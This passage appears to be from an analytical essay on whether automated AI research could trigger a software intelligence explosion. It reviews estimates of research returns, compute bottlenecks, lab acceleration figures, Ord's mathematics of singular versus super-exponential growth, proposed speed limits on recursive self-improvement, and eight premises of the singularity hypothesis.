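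How fast and how far software would improve depends on more than whether the return is above 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) also consider the initial speed-up from automation and the distance to the limits of software. Even with a return of 2, software would improve little if it were already close to its limits.

### Capability and efficiency as separate conditions

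Eth and Davidson measure every kind of progress on one scale. An improvement in what AI can do counts as a doubling if it adds as much to the AI's output as running twice as many copies. Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI objects to this scale in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds that implausible.

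His model therefore separates capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) from efficiency (its output on them per unit of computing power). Capability gains alone can't cause an explosion, as the earlier example of chips spread over more tasks showed. Efficiency gains alone can't either, because research then has to wait for the tasks that only people can do. Even with unlimited AI labour, the total amount of research can't exceed:

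Human research capacity / (1 − share of tasks automated)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how well extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. If σ is 0, extra work can't make up for any of the shortfall, and automating 90 per cent of tasks speeds up research at most tenfold, the same limit as in the earlier example of a project with one fixed experiment. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the limit is sixfold for automating half the tasks and more than 350-fold for automating 90 per cent. Nobody has measured σ for AI research, so he takes the figure from a model of the wider economy.

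A software intelligence explosion requires both quantities to improve fast enough, which means the return for each must be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli combines four estimates of how fast the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance falls, and finds an average improvement of about 2.5-fold a year, or 1.33 doublings. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories have been growing about 2.4-fold a year, or 1.24 doublings. Dividing 1.33 by 1.24 gives a return of 1.07 for efficiency.

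He measures capability by METR's time horizons. He assumes that AI can do all research tasks up to a certain length and none of the longer ones. From data on how long such tasks take people, he estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining work. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. These figures give a return of 3.45.

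Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, varying all the inputs within the range of published evidence.

| | Central estimate | Median of simulations | 95 per cent interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability return | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions held, and an explosion followed, in 49 per cent of the simulations. In 37 per cent only the capability return was high enough, in 7 per cent only the efficiency return was, and in 7 per cent neither was. Tadepalli warns against treating 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, because it had the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations.

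The largest source of uncertainty is the speed of efficiency progress. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth led to an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. The four estimates behind the average also differ widely. The one based on the price of running AI models implies that efficiency grows 3.2-fold a year, which alone would give a return of about 1.4. Another, limited to improvements that work equally well at every scale of computing, is a 2.6-fold gain over eleven years, which would give a return of about 0.1.

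The capability return looks safer but depends on stronger assumptions. METR's results, such as those for GPT-5, show no sharp cut-off at a single task length. The estimate of how research work divides between short and long tasks is also based on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours.

The model leaves out several things that could change the answer in either direction. It doesn't include the computing power needed for experiments and for training new models, and a shortage of either could prevent an explosion. If AI systems became much better than people at choosing what to research, the model would count that only as a gain in efficiency. People always do some of the tasks in the model, so it can't show what would happen once AI did all the research.

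### What a return of 1.07 would mean

Growth speeds up if the return is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1, but both happen gradually when it is close to 1. In the long run of Tadepalli's model, each doubling of cumulative research, adjusted for duplicated effort, multiplies the growth rate by 2^(return − 1). With a return of 1.07, each doubling therefore raises the growth rate by only about 5 per cent, and it takes about fourteen doublings for growth to become twice as fast.

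Suppose that efficiency is now doubling every six months, the return stays constant, and researchers never duplicate each other's work. A thousandfold improvement takes about ten doublings.

| Efficiency return | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 2.52 (top of Tadepalli's interval) | 34% shorter | 17 months |
| 1.07 (central estimate) | 4% shorter | 49 months |
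| 1 | the same | 60 months |
| 0.93 | 5% longer | 77 months |
| 0.45 (bottom of the interval) | 133% longer | about 1,800 years |

Someone who watched AI progress for four years could hardly tell a return of 1.07 from a return of 1, although only the higher one counts as an explosion. A return slightly above 1 need not cause a sudden jump. The ends of the interval matter much more than whether the central estimate is above or below 1, because a thousandfold gain would take a year and a half at the high end and longer than the time since the Roman Empire at the low end.

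Eth and Davidson point out that returns must eventually fall to zero as software approaches the best that a fixed set of chips can run. Returns would therefore not stay constant for 1,800 years, or even for long during a rapid explosion.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which uses a lot of computing power. A million AI researchers without spare chips could propose experiments but not run them. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes this limit as one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion.

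Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to measure the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, or how easily the first can replace the second. If the elasticity is above 1, extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips, for example by choosing and designing experiments more carefully. An explosion then requires only that the return to research be above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, the fixed supply of computing power limits how much research gets done, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improved. If they did, human researchers could have set one off by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

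They estimate the elasticity from the choices four AI laboratories (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) made between 2014 and 2024. Over those years computing power became much cheaper compared with salaries. If a laboratory can easily replace staff with chips, it should respond by buying much more computing power per employee.

On the simplest reading of the data, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power in AI laboratories is 2.58. This means that when salaries double relative to the price of computing, computing power per employee rises about sixfold. If that reading is right, labour and computing power are good substitutes, and a shortage of chips wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion.

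But the laboratories may have bought more chips because the best models kept getting larger, and an experiment on a small model may reveal little about a very large one. In their second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore count how many experiments a laboratory could run at the scale of its best models, and the estimated elasticity falls to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that hiring more researchers adds nothing unless the laboratory also runs more large experiments.

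More efficient software doesn't easily solve this problem. Suppose that training a leading model takes 300 units of computing power and the laboratory has 100 units for research, enough for a third of a full-scale experiment. If software becomes ten times as efficient, the laboratory can repeat its old experiments with a tenth of the computing power. But if it also uses the better software to train a more advanced model with the same 300 units, a full-scale experiment on the new model still takes 300 units, and the laboratory still has enough for only a third of one.

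Eth and Davidson reply that researchers can often learn what they need from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. This is good reason to think that laboratories can run many more useful experiments than they could at full scale. However, Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage, even a thousandfold one, doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To keep progress accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small experiments. They might well do so, but OpenAI's success with GPT-4 doesn't show that they would.

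The data are too limited to show which version is right. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The second version depends on this ratio, so the assumption makes the number of full-scale experiments constant. They admit that the assumption could be badly wrong. The first version uses better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of the best models should not have changed the answer. Tadepalli's 49 per cent therefore does not account for an obstacle that may be decisive or may hardly matter.

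### What the laboratories report

These estimates mostly describe years when AI did little of the research. By 2026 it was doing much more, and laboratories had begun to publish figures. The most detailed are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026).

Some of the figures measure how much OpenAI's research staff use AI. Until June 2026, coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs on their own) ran for fewer hours in the research organisation than people worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. These figures show rapid adoption, but they don't measure results, since an agent can run all day without producing anything useful.

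Other figures measure results more directly. Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since OpenAI began tracking them in January 2025, though the company's computing power had also grown. Agents succeeded at a larger share of the tasks researchers gave them in July than in January, but OpenAI relied on an AI system to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning.

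OpenAI concludes that it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But it expects overall progress to speed up less than these figures do, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and computing power may become a tighter limit as other obstacles disappear.

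None of this measures how much faster AI models are improving because of AI. One example that does is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that, according to Whitfill and Wu, found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1 per cent. If efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, that equals roughly four days of ordinary progress. This is a single discovery from 2025, and later systems have probably contributed more, but it shows how different a gain in efficiency is from a count of hours worked.

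Staff estimates are another kind of evidence. OpenAI reports that many employees have the impression that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but it publishes no survey figure. Several AI researchers told Eth and Davidson that Copilot, an early code-completion tool, had made them about twice as productive while programming. Even if they were right, whole projects would speed up by less, because programming is only part of the work.

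In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use staff estimates to judge how strong the feedback loop is now. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and calculate that progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. From the speed-up that engineers report, they estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, gains of 9 per cent a point would make research 2.4 times as productive, but self-sustaining progress would require it to become four times as productive.

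The loop was therefore not self-sustaining in September 2026, and if engineers overestimate how much AI helps them, it was further from the threshold than estimated. But Cunningham and colleagues also find that the effect has been growing stronger, and they don't rule out that it will soon be strong enough to sustain the loop. It should strengthen as AI takes over more of the work. Doubling the AI labour adds only 10 per cent to total research labour if AI supplies a tenth of it, but 90 per cent if AI supplies nine-tenths.

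This also helps explain why they find the loop too weak while Tadepalli's central estimates are just above the threshold, and both could be right. They estimate how strong the loop is today, when people still do a large part of the research. He asks what would eventually happen if recent trends in capability and efficiency continued, by which time AI would be doing almost all the research.

Better models don't prove that the loop is strengthening. *What Improves, Who Drives It* points out that a process can keep producing more capable agents while its method of improving them stays the same. To measure the loop, outsiders would need to know how much AI contributes to the improvements.

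Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces. They also ask for the growth of the laboratories' software efficiency and the division of research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI models. Anthropic has sorted its research on models into 378 kinds of task and rated how far it has automated each, but Tadepalli notes that it has published only overall shares. Efficiency data from inside the laboratories would narrow the largest uncertainty in his model, and a breakdown of spending would replace the assumption that research always uses a third as much computing power as training.

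## Growth that accelerates and growth that reaches infinity

In the economists' simplest models, a return to research that stays above 1 speeds up progress and takes AI's efficiency past every finite level by a definite date. At Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07, if the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, efficiency becomes infinite after a little over eleven years. Hardly anyone thinks this will really happen. Growth can also keep accelerating for ever without reaching infinity, and Ord argues that the usual models hide this possibility.

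He separates two kinds of growth. Super-exponential growth eventually overtakes every exponential, because its percentage rate keeps rising without limit. Singular growth passes every finite level before some fixed date. An intelligence explosion doesn't have to be singular. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), for example, describes an explosion in which years of AI progress would happen in months or less, which doesn't require infinite growth.

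### How a curve reaches infinity

In one of the simplest examples of singular growth, an ability A improves at a rate equal to its own square:

dA/dt = A²

A system that is twice as capable therefore improves four times as fast. If A is 1 at time 0, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t). A reaches 2 at time 0.5, 10 at time 0.9 and 100 at time 0.99, and it passes every finite level before time 1. The first doubling takes half a unit of time, the next a quarter and the one after that an eighth, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit of time.

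There is a general test for whether this happens. Let f(A) be the speed of improvement when the ability is at level A. The time needed for a small gain is the size of the gain divided by the speed, so adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives the date of the infinity:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

Growth is singular if the total time is finite, a requirement Ord calls the blow-up condition. Otherwise A never becomes infinite, however fast it grows. Ord adds that f(A) must be above zero at every level, since A would otherwise stop rising partway. When f(A) is A² and A₀ is 1, the total time is 1. When f(A) is A, growth is exponential. Every doubling then takes 0.69 units of time, so the infinitely many doublings needed to reach infinity would take forever.

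The roboticist Hans Moravec worked out what happens between these two cases. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he writes that he was surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough to produce an infinity. Any exponent above 1 is enough. If the exponent is 1 + 1/n and A starts at 1, A reaches infinity at time n, so an exponent of 1.01 only delays this until time 100.

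Economists usually write the speed of improvement as A raised to some power. In these models, an exponent of 1 gives exponential growth and any higher exponent gives growth that reaches infinity in finite time, so all super-exponential growth is singular. Ord objects that this result comes from the choice of formula, and nobody has shown that AI progress follows such a formula.

### Faster than every exponential, but never infinite

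Ord's main counterexample multiplies A by its own natural logarithm:

dA/dt = A × log(A)

The percentage growth rate is now log(A), which rises without limit, so A overtakes every exponential. But log(A) grows only exponentially. If A has reached 2¹⁰, it takes 0.69 units of time to reach 2²⁰ and another 0.69 to reach 2⁴⁰. The exponent keeps doubling but is finite at every date, so A is too.

The table compares three rules, each starting from a level of 2.

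| Level reached | dA/dt = A | dA/dt = A × log(A) | dA/dt = A² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 6.2 | 2.3 | 0.499 |
| 1 million | 13.1 | 3.0 | 0.499999 |
| 1 followed by 100 zeros | 229.6 | 5.8 | just under 0.5 |
| Infinity | never | never | 0.5 |

Kurzweil preferred the middle rule. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, he notes that even squaring leads to an infinity, and says that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with apparently finite matter and energy. He derives the logarithm from the value of networks. If the internet doubles in size, it becomes more useful to each user but not twice as useful, and he thinks each user's benefit grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of users. The value of the whole network is then the number of users multiplied by that logarithm.

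Kurzweil's evidence was that computing power for a given price had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle of the century and every year by 2005. That acceleration has not continued. The DeepMind estimate that computing power per dollar improves 1.5-fold per year means a doubling about every 20 months. The equation might still describe some other quantity, but the trend he matched it to no longer supports it.

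Ord offers a version for AI research. If each AI researcher contributes a little more when there are more colleagues to learn from, the combined output of A researchers could be proportional to A × log(A). He considers this plausible but fragile. Duplicated work or a growing scarcity of ideas could easily slow growth below this rate, while Moravec found that squaring the logarithm is enough to make growth reach infinity in a finite time. Ord says that if smooth equations fully described the process, this kind of growth would be little more than an interesting footnote.

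### Growth in steps

In smooth equations, every tiny gain immediately helps produce the next one. But a better training method produces a better AI researcher only after somebody has used it to train a model, which can take months.

Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are so short that we often don't notice them, and a smooth equation describes the rising volume well enough. In AI, the steps may last months or years.

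To see what difference this makes, take the rule that led to infinity at time 1 and apply it in steps of one unit. At each step, the ability grows by its own square:

next A = A + A²

Starting from 1, the sequence runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. It soon outgrows any exponential, but it never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of steps can happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same would be true under any other rule for the size of the steps, even one that raised the ability to the power of itself.

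The contrast comes from compounding. Money that earns 100 per cent interest a year doubles if the bank compounds it annually and grows 2.72-fold if the bank compounds it continuously, a modest difference. Under the squaring rule, A grows from 1 to 2 in one unit of time if the gains compound once in that period, to 2.6 if they compound twice and to 6.1 if they compound ten times. It reaches infinity in that time only if the gains compound continuously, which means infinitely often.

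### The generation-time theorem

The steps need not all take the same amount of time. Ord uses "generation time", a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, to mean the time it takes to go round the feedback loop once. If AI gets faster at building AI, the generation time should fall.

His theorem covers any loop in which the ability changes only when a trip ends. Growth in such a loop is singular if and only if two conditions both hold:

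- The generation times of all the trips, added together, come to a finite total.
- The ability would pass every finite level if the trips went on for ever.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many trips can end before any given date, and finitely many finite gains add up to a finite amount. If the ability has a ceiling, even infinitely many trips can't raise it past that ceiling. So both conditions are necessary. If both hold, infinitely many trips end before a fixed date and together raise the ability past every level, which is what singular growth means.

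For growth to reach infinity in a finite time, the generation time has to fall to zero fast enough that the total time stays finite. If the generations take 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total is 2. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, each is still shorter than the last, but the total grows without limit.

Doing very well on one condition can't make up for failing the other. Ord imagines a loop whose nth trip takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2 to the power of A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, all in just over two units of time. Yet this growth is not singular, because the generation times have no finite total. In his second loop, the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to A. This growth is singular, because the generation times fall slightly faster and so have a finite total of about 100.6. But after 100 units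 of time, little more than half a unit before A reaches infinity, A has gained only about 516. For anyone worried about the effects of AI, the first loop is far more worrying, although it never reaches infinity.

A shrinking doubling time therefore doesn't show that growth is singular. In the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, every step brings a larger percentage gain than the last, so the doubling time falls from 1 step to 0.63, 0.36 and 0.18, and keeps falling towards zero. Yet the growth isn't singular, because every step takes the same amount of time. Ord concludes that once a model includes delays, super-exponential growth that isn't singular becomes the normal case rather than a curiosity.

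### Solomonoff's loop with a floor

The speed explosion is the standard example of a falling generation time. In Ord's simplified version of Solomonoff's model, successive doublings of speed take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years.

Solomonoff's own equations are smooth, and their infinity arrives at a date that depends on spending. He lets c be the size of the computer science community, including AI systems, with the human community at the start equal to 1. R is yearly spending on AI computers, on a scale where 1 would buy, at the starting price, as much capacity as the whole human community. With computing costs initially halving every four years, his equations combine into:

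dc/dt = 0.087 × (c² − 1) + R

Because of the c² term, any spending leads to an infinity. The wait is about four and a half years if R is 1, eleven years if R is 0.1 and twenty-one and a half years if R is 0.01, so a budget a hundred times smaller makes the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff forecast only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven-year case. He also knew that costs had kept falling only because of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and that faith in the next ones rested on past performance.

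Now suppose that no doubling in Ord's version can take less than three months, perhaps because a chip factory can't change its equipment any faster.

| Years from the start | Speed without a floor | Speed with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | – | 512 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 |
| 10 | – | about 537 million |

The two columns are identical for the first three years and nine months. After that, the growth rate in the version with a floor stops rising and stays at sixteenfold a year, which is ordinary exponential growth.

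Ord thinks a floor of some kind is very likely. Some feedback loops in AI take decades, such as inventing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. Improving the main training run takes months. An AI agent can redesign its own scaffold, the software that surrounds the model and gives it tools, in seconds. But the scaffold is only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, so this loop would probably soon run out of improvements if the model stayed the same.

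A law could impose a floor too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants legislation to include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself*, 2026). During Anthropic's wait, the company won't use a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable, but may use it for safety and security work, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026).

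Ord's theorem implies that a wait of this kind would rule out singular growth if it covered every cycle of the loop. A 90-day wait would allow at most four generations a year and a 60-day wait at most six, before counting training time. Progress could still be fast, because the wait doesn't limit how much one generation can gain. Four generations a year that each doubled AI's ability would give the same sixteenfold annual growth as in the table. The legal wait would also apply only to models significantly more capable than earlier ones, so a chain of small updates might avoid it.

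*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses the blow-up condition to study other controls, including caps on electrical power and evaluations that a system must pass before development continues. A control rules out infinity if it keeps improvement slow enough that the total in the blow-up condition has no limit. A fixed cap on speed would do this. If A can gain at most 10 points a year, it can grow no faster than a straight line.

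### What depends on the measure

There is no agreed scale for intelligence, so it matters which of these distinctions still hold when the scale changes. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), Moravec measured the same progress in two ways, by the speed of computers, V, and by the knowledge of how to build them, W. Each addition to knowledge multiplies speed, so W is the logarithm of V.

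Moravec assumes that knowledge grows at a steady rate while people do the research. Computing speed then grows exponentially, which is Moore's law. Both descriptions are correct, so whether progress is exponential depends on the measure chosen. Elo ratings in chess raise the same difficulty. Kurzweil's double exponential also depends on the measure, since its logarithm is an ordinary exponential, and the logarithm of that is a straight line.

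Moravec then lets computers produce all the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed. Speed and knowledge now become infinite at the same moment, though knowledge rises much more slowly. A thousandth of a unit of time before that moment, speed is 1,000 and knowledge is 6.9. A millionth of a unit before it, they are 1 million and 13.8. Taking the logarithm again would slow the rise further but would not change when it reaches infinity, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. Singular growth is therefore more robust than super-exponential growth, which may disappear when one takes a logarithm.

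However, it does not hold under every change of measure. Engineers often describe a machine by its mean time between failures. Suppose an AI system fails at 10 per cent of its tasks, and the failure rate drops by one percentage point a month.

| Month | Tasks done correctly | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 8 | 98% | 50 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 9.9 | 99.9% | 1,000 |
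| 10 | 100% | infinite |

Reliability rises in a straight line and stops at 100 per cent. The number of tasks per failure follows the same curve as the squaring rule and goes to infinity in month 10. This infinity is possible because it means only that the system has stopped making mistakes on these tasks.

Physicists met a similar problem with black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description had an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can return. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from his choice of coordinates. The infinity at the centre remains whichever coordinates are used.

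METR's time horizon is rather like a mean time between failures. A model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's collection, however long they were. It might still be unable to learn continually or come up with original ideas, and another system might do the same tasks with far less computing power. Ord also doubts that infinities of this sort would drive an explosion, because they are infinite durations and don't reduce the generation time to zero.

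### How a real explosion might unfold

Ord describes a scenario he finds plausible, in which each generation of AI improves on the ability of the last by the same factor. While people do all the research, growth is exponential at a human pace. As AI takes over the research, the generation time falls and the growth rate rises, making growth super-exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again, but at a machine pace. Finally, AI's ability levels off as it approaches a limit on intelligence or efficiency.

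This account involves no singular growth, but an equation that reaches infinity in finite time might still fit the super-exponential period better than an exponential would.

Some evidence suggests that the growth rate has started to climb. The Straits Times reports that in November 2026 METR found Anthropic's models to be improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. We would expect this early in the super-exponential stretch, but also if AI had given research a single boost that will not grow, and one figure is not enough to show which is happening.

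Even a single boost could matter a great deal, since research at ten times the speed would bring a decade of progress every year. But according to Wiblin's (2026) summary of a July interview, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion.

### What the returns so far can show

Suppose that AI's ability, A, has grown exponentially from 1 to a million, that its rate of growth has equalled A throughout, and that we have perfect data for the whole period. If the rate continues to equal A, A never reaches infinity. If the rate equals A²/1,000,000 from then on, A reaches infinity one unit of time later, even though both rules give the same rate at a million. No measurement made on the way to a million could have shown which rule would apply afterwards.

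Data that look explosive can also come from growth that never reaches infinity. If an ability grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, the ability grows about 310-fold in the first year but is still finite at every date. Someone who knows only the economists' formula will wrongly conclude from the first three months that it is heading for infinity. Ord's smooth version of this pattern, e^(0.05t²) with t in months, also stays finite at every date.

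This follows from the blow-up condition, which adds up the time spent at every level from the start to infinity. Slow growth over one range can be followed by very fast growth over another, or the reverse. A return above 1, such as economists have estimated for AI research, therefore implies singular growth only if the return stays above 1, by some margin, at every higher level. Ord still counts a return above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and a return below 1 as limited evidence against one. Measurements of AI's ability are also so rough that a return close to 1 would be very weak evidence either way.

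Jafari and colleagues are more optimistic about testing. They propose to track how the speed of improvement changes as capability rises, and to treat a more than proportional increase as a warning. This could be useful, but it can't show that growth is singular or that it will stay finite, because it covers only levels that AI has already reached. The result also depends on the measure. If an ability grows exponentially, a 1 per cent rise in the ability brings a 1 per cent rise in its speed of improvement, but if we measure the same ability by its logarithm, the speed stays constant. Jafari and colleagues therefore fix one standard scale, based on how far a system's errors are above the lowest achievable level. That makes different teams' results comparable, but it doesn't show that this scale is the one that matters for an explosion.

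Ord recommends looking at other evidence, particularly how the return has been changing and how far the generation time could fall. He suggests that governments might require the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for later training on problems with checkable answers. Estimating how far those times could fall would also require knowing which parts of the process nobody can shorten, such as an experiment that takes a fixed number of weeks.

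## How a critic can accept rapid progress and reject the singularity

Past progress can't show whether AI will go on to improve itself explosively, but by late 2026 AI was clearly improving fast. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. By October AI had solved hundreds more important open problems, as Benjamin Todd reports in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

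Almost nobody expected AI to solve a problem like Navier–Stokes so soon. Todd compares forecasts with 18 months of progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve such a problem until about 2054. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AI might well match human general intelligence by 2030, yet he gave it only a 7 per cent chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

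| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
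| GDP and employment | no large effect yet (most forecasters) | no large effect by October 2026 |

Forecasters underestimated what AI could do and how much revenue its makers would earn, but most were right about the wider economy. Scientists also report a gap between faster work and finished results. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, but about 41 per cent said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

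These results show that progress is fast, but they don't show whether AI is driving it. Todd had expected progress to continue because developers were training models on more data, using more reinforcement learning, giving models longer to think and building better agents. People could do all of that without a feedback loop. A solution to the Navier–Stokes problem also doesn't make the next model better at designing models.

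More direct evidence comes from METR, which found that Anthropic's models made about two years' ordinary progress in one. According to Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration, or about 0.8 of a year's ordinary progress, to AI's help with writing code. METR called the estimate highly uncertain, and Anthropic withheld the most useful evidence because it might help competitors. The study suggests that the loop exists, but an explosion would require AI's contribution to keep growing as models improve.

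A forecast that has been accurate about AI's progress so far can still be wrong about what comes next. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and they raised that estimate to about 75 per cent in July. That is a good record for such an aggressive scenario, but the predictions they graded cover only the years before the jump to superintelligence.

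### Eight premises a critic can reject

The singularity hypothesis depends on at least eight premises. A critic needs to reject only one, but some are much harder to reject than others.

| Premise | What a critic who rejects it must believe | Is rapid progress still possible? | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will reach the human level | Machines will remain worse than an average person at much of what minds do | Yes, in the fields where machines do well | AI has solved famous mathematical problems but is still weak at some kinds of judgement |
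| AI will go beyond the human level | Progress will stall at almost exactly our own ability | Only up to that point | Machines already beat everyone at chess and have solved problems that defeated mathematicians; the question is open for general ability |
| Better AI is proportionately better at building AI | Gains will shrink unless people keep adding effort and chips | Yes, while spending keeps growing | Estimates of the return to research fall on both sides of the threshold |
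| No bottleneck will last | Some slow step will always limit the pace | Yes, up to the limit that the slow step sets | Many scientists report a growing backlog; it is unclear how far a shortage of chips limits AI research |
| Other abilities will improve along with AI research | A superhuman AI researcher could still be a poor strategist or negotiator | Yes, but unevenly | Models do much better at coding than at designing useful tests or judging arguments |
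| There is ample room above us | Even the best possible mind would be little better than people with good tools | Yes, until AI nears the ceiling | Hard to believe for mathematics; open for tasks such as predicting elections |
| Nobody will stop it | People or machines will hold back and keep holding back | Yes, until they stop | Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which delays the loop but doesn't stop it |
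| Superior intelligence will quickly bring power over the world | Even a far superior mind would have to wait for permission, experiments and factories | Yes, even with an explosion inside the laboratory | AI had no large effect on GDP or employment by October |

A critic would now find it hard to deny that AI will reach or pass the human level, because they would have to explain why machines that can solve problems that generations of mathematicians could not solve will never match an average person overall. They can more easily doubt that progress will be self-reinforcing. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, for example, predicts a year or more of rapid progress but questions whether language models can then keep accelerating progress on their own. Thorstad also doubts that the growth will last, mainly because of diminishing returns and bottlenecks.

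The last premise is needed only for the claim that an intelligence explosion would soon transform human history, not for the claim that one would occur. A critic could therefore accept every other premise, expect superintelligence within a few years and still reject the singularity hypothesis.

A critic can also have moderate doubts about several premises. If each of the eight premises is 80 per cent likely given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all eight are true is about 17 per cent. If each is 95 per cent likely, the chance is about 66 per cent. Small differences of opinion about each premise can therefore lead to a large disagreement about the singularity.

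None of the eight premises requires intelligence to be a single quantity, so a critic can accept Kelly's claim that intelligence has many dimensions without rejecting any of them. To reject Chalmers's argument from G and H, the critic must also deny that programming ability would amplify itself or that enough other abilities would increase with it.

In *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) reject both the single scale of intelligence and the idea of one enormous mind that improves itself. They still expect what they call an intelligence explosion, but they expect intelligence to be plural, social and closely connected with people.

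### Narayanan and Kapoor: the limits are outside the laboratory

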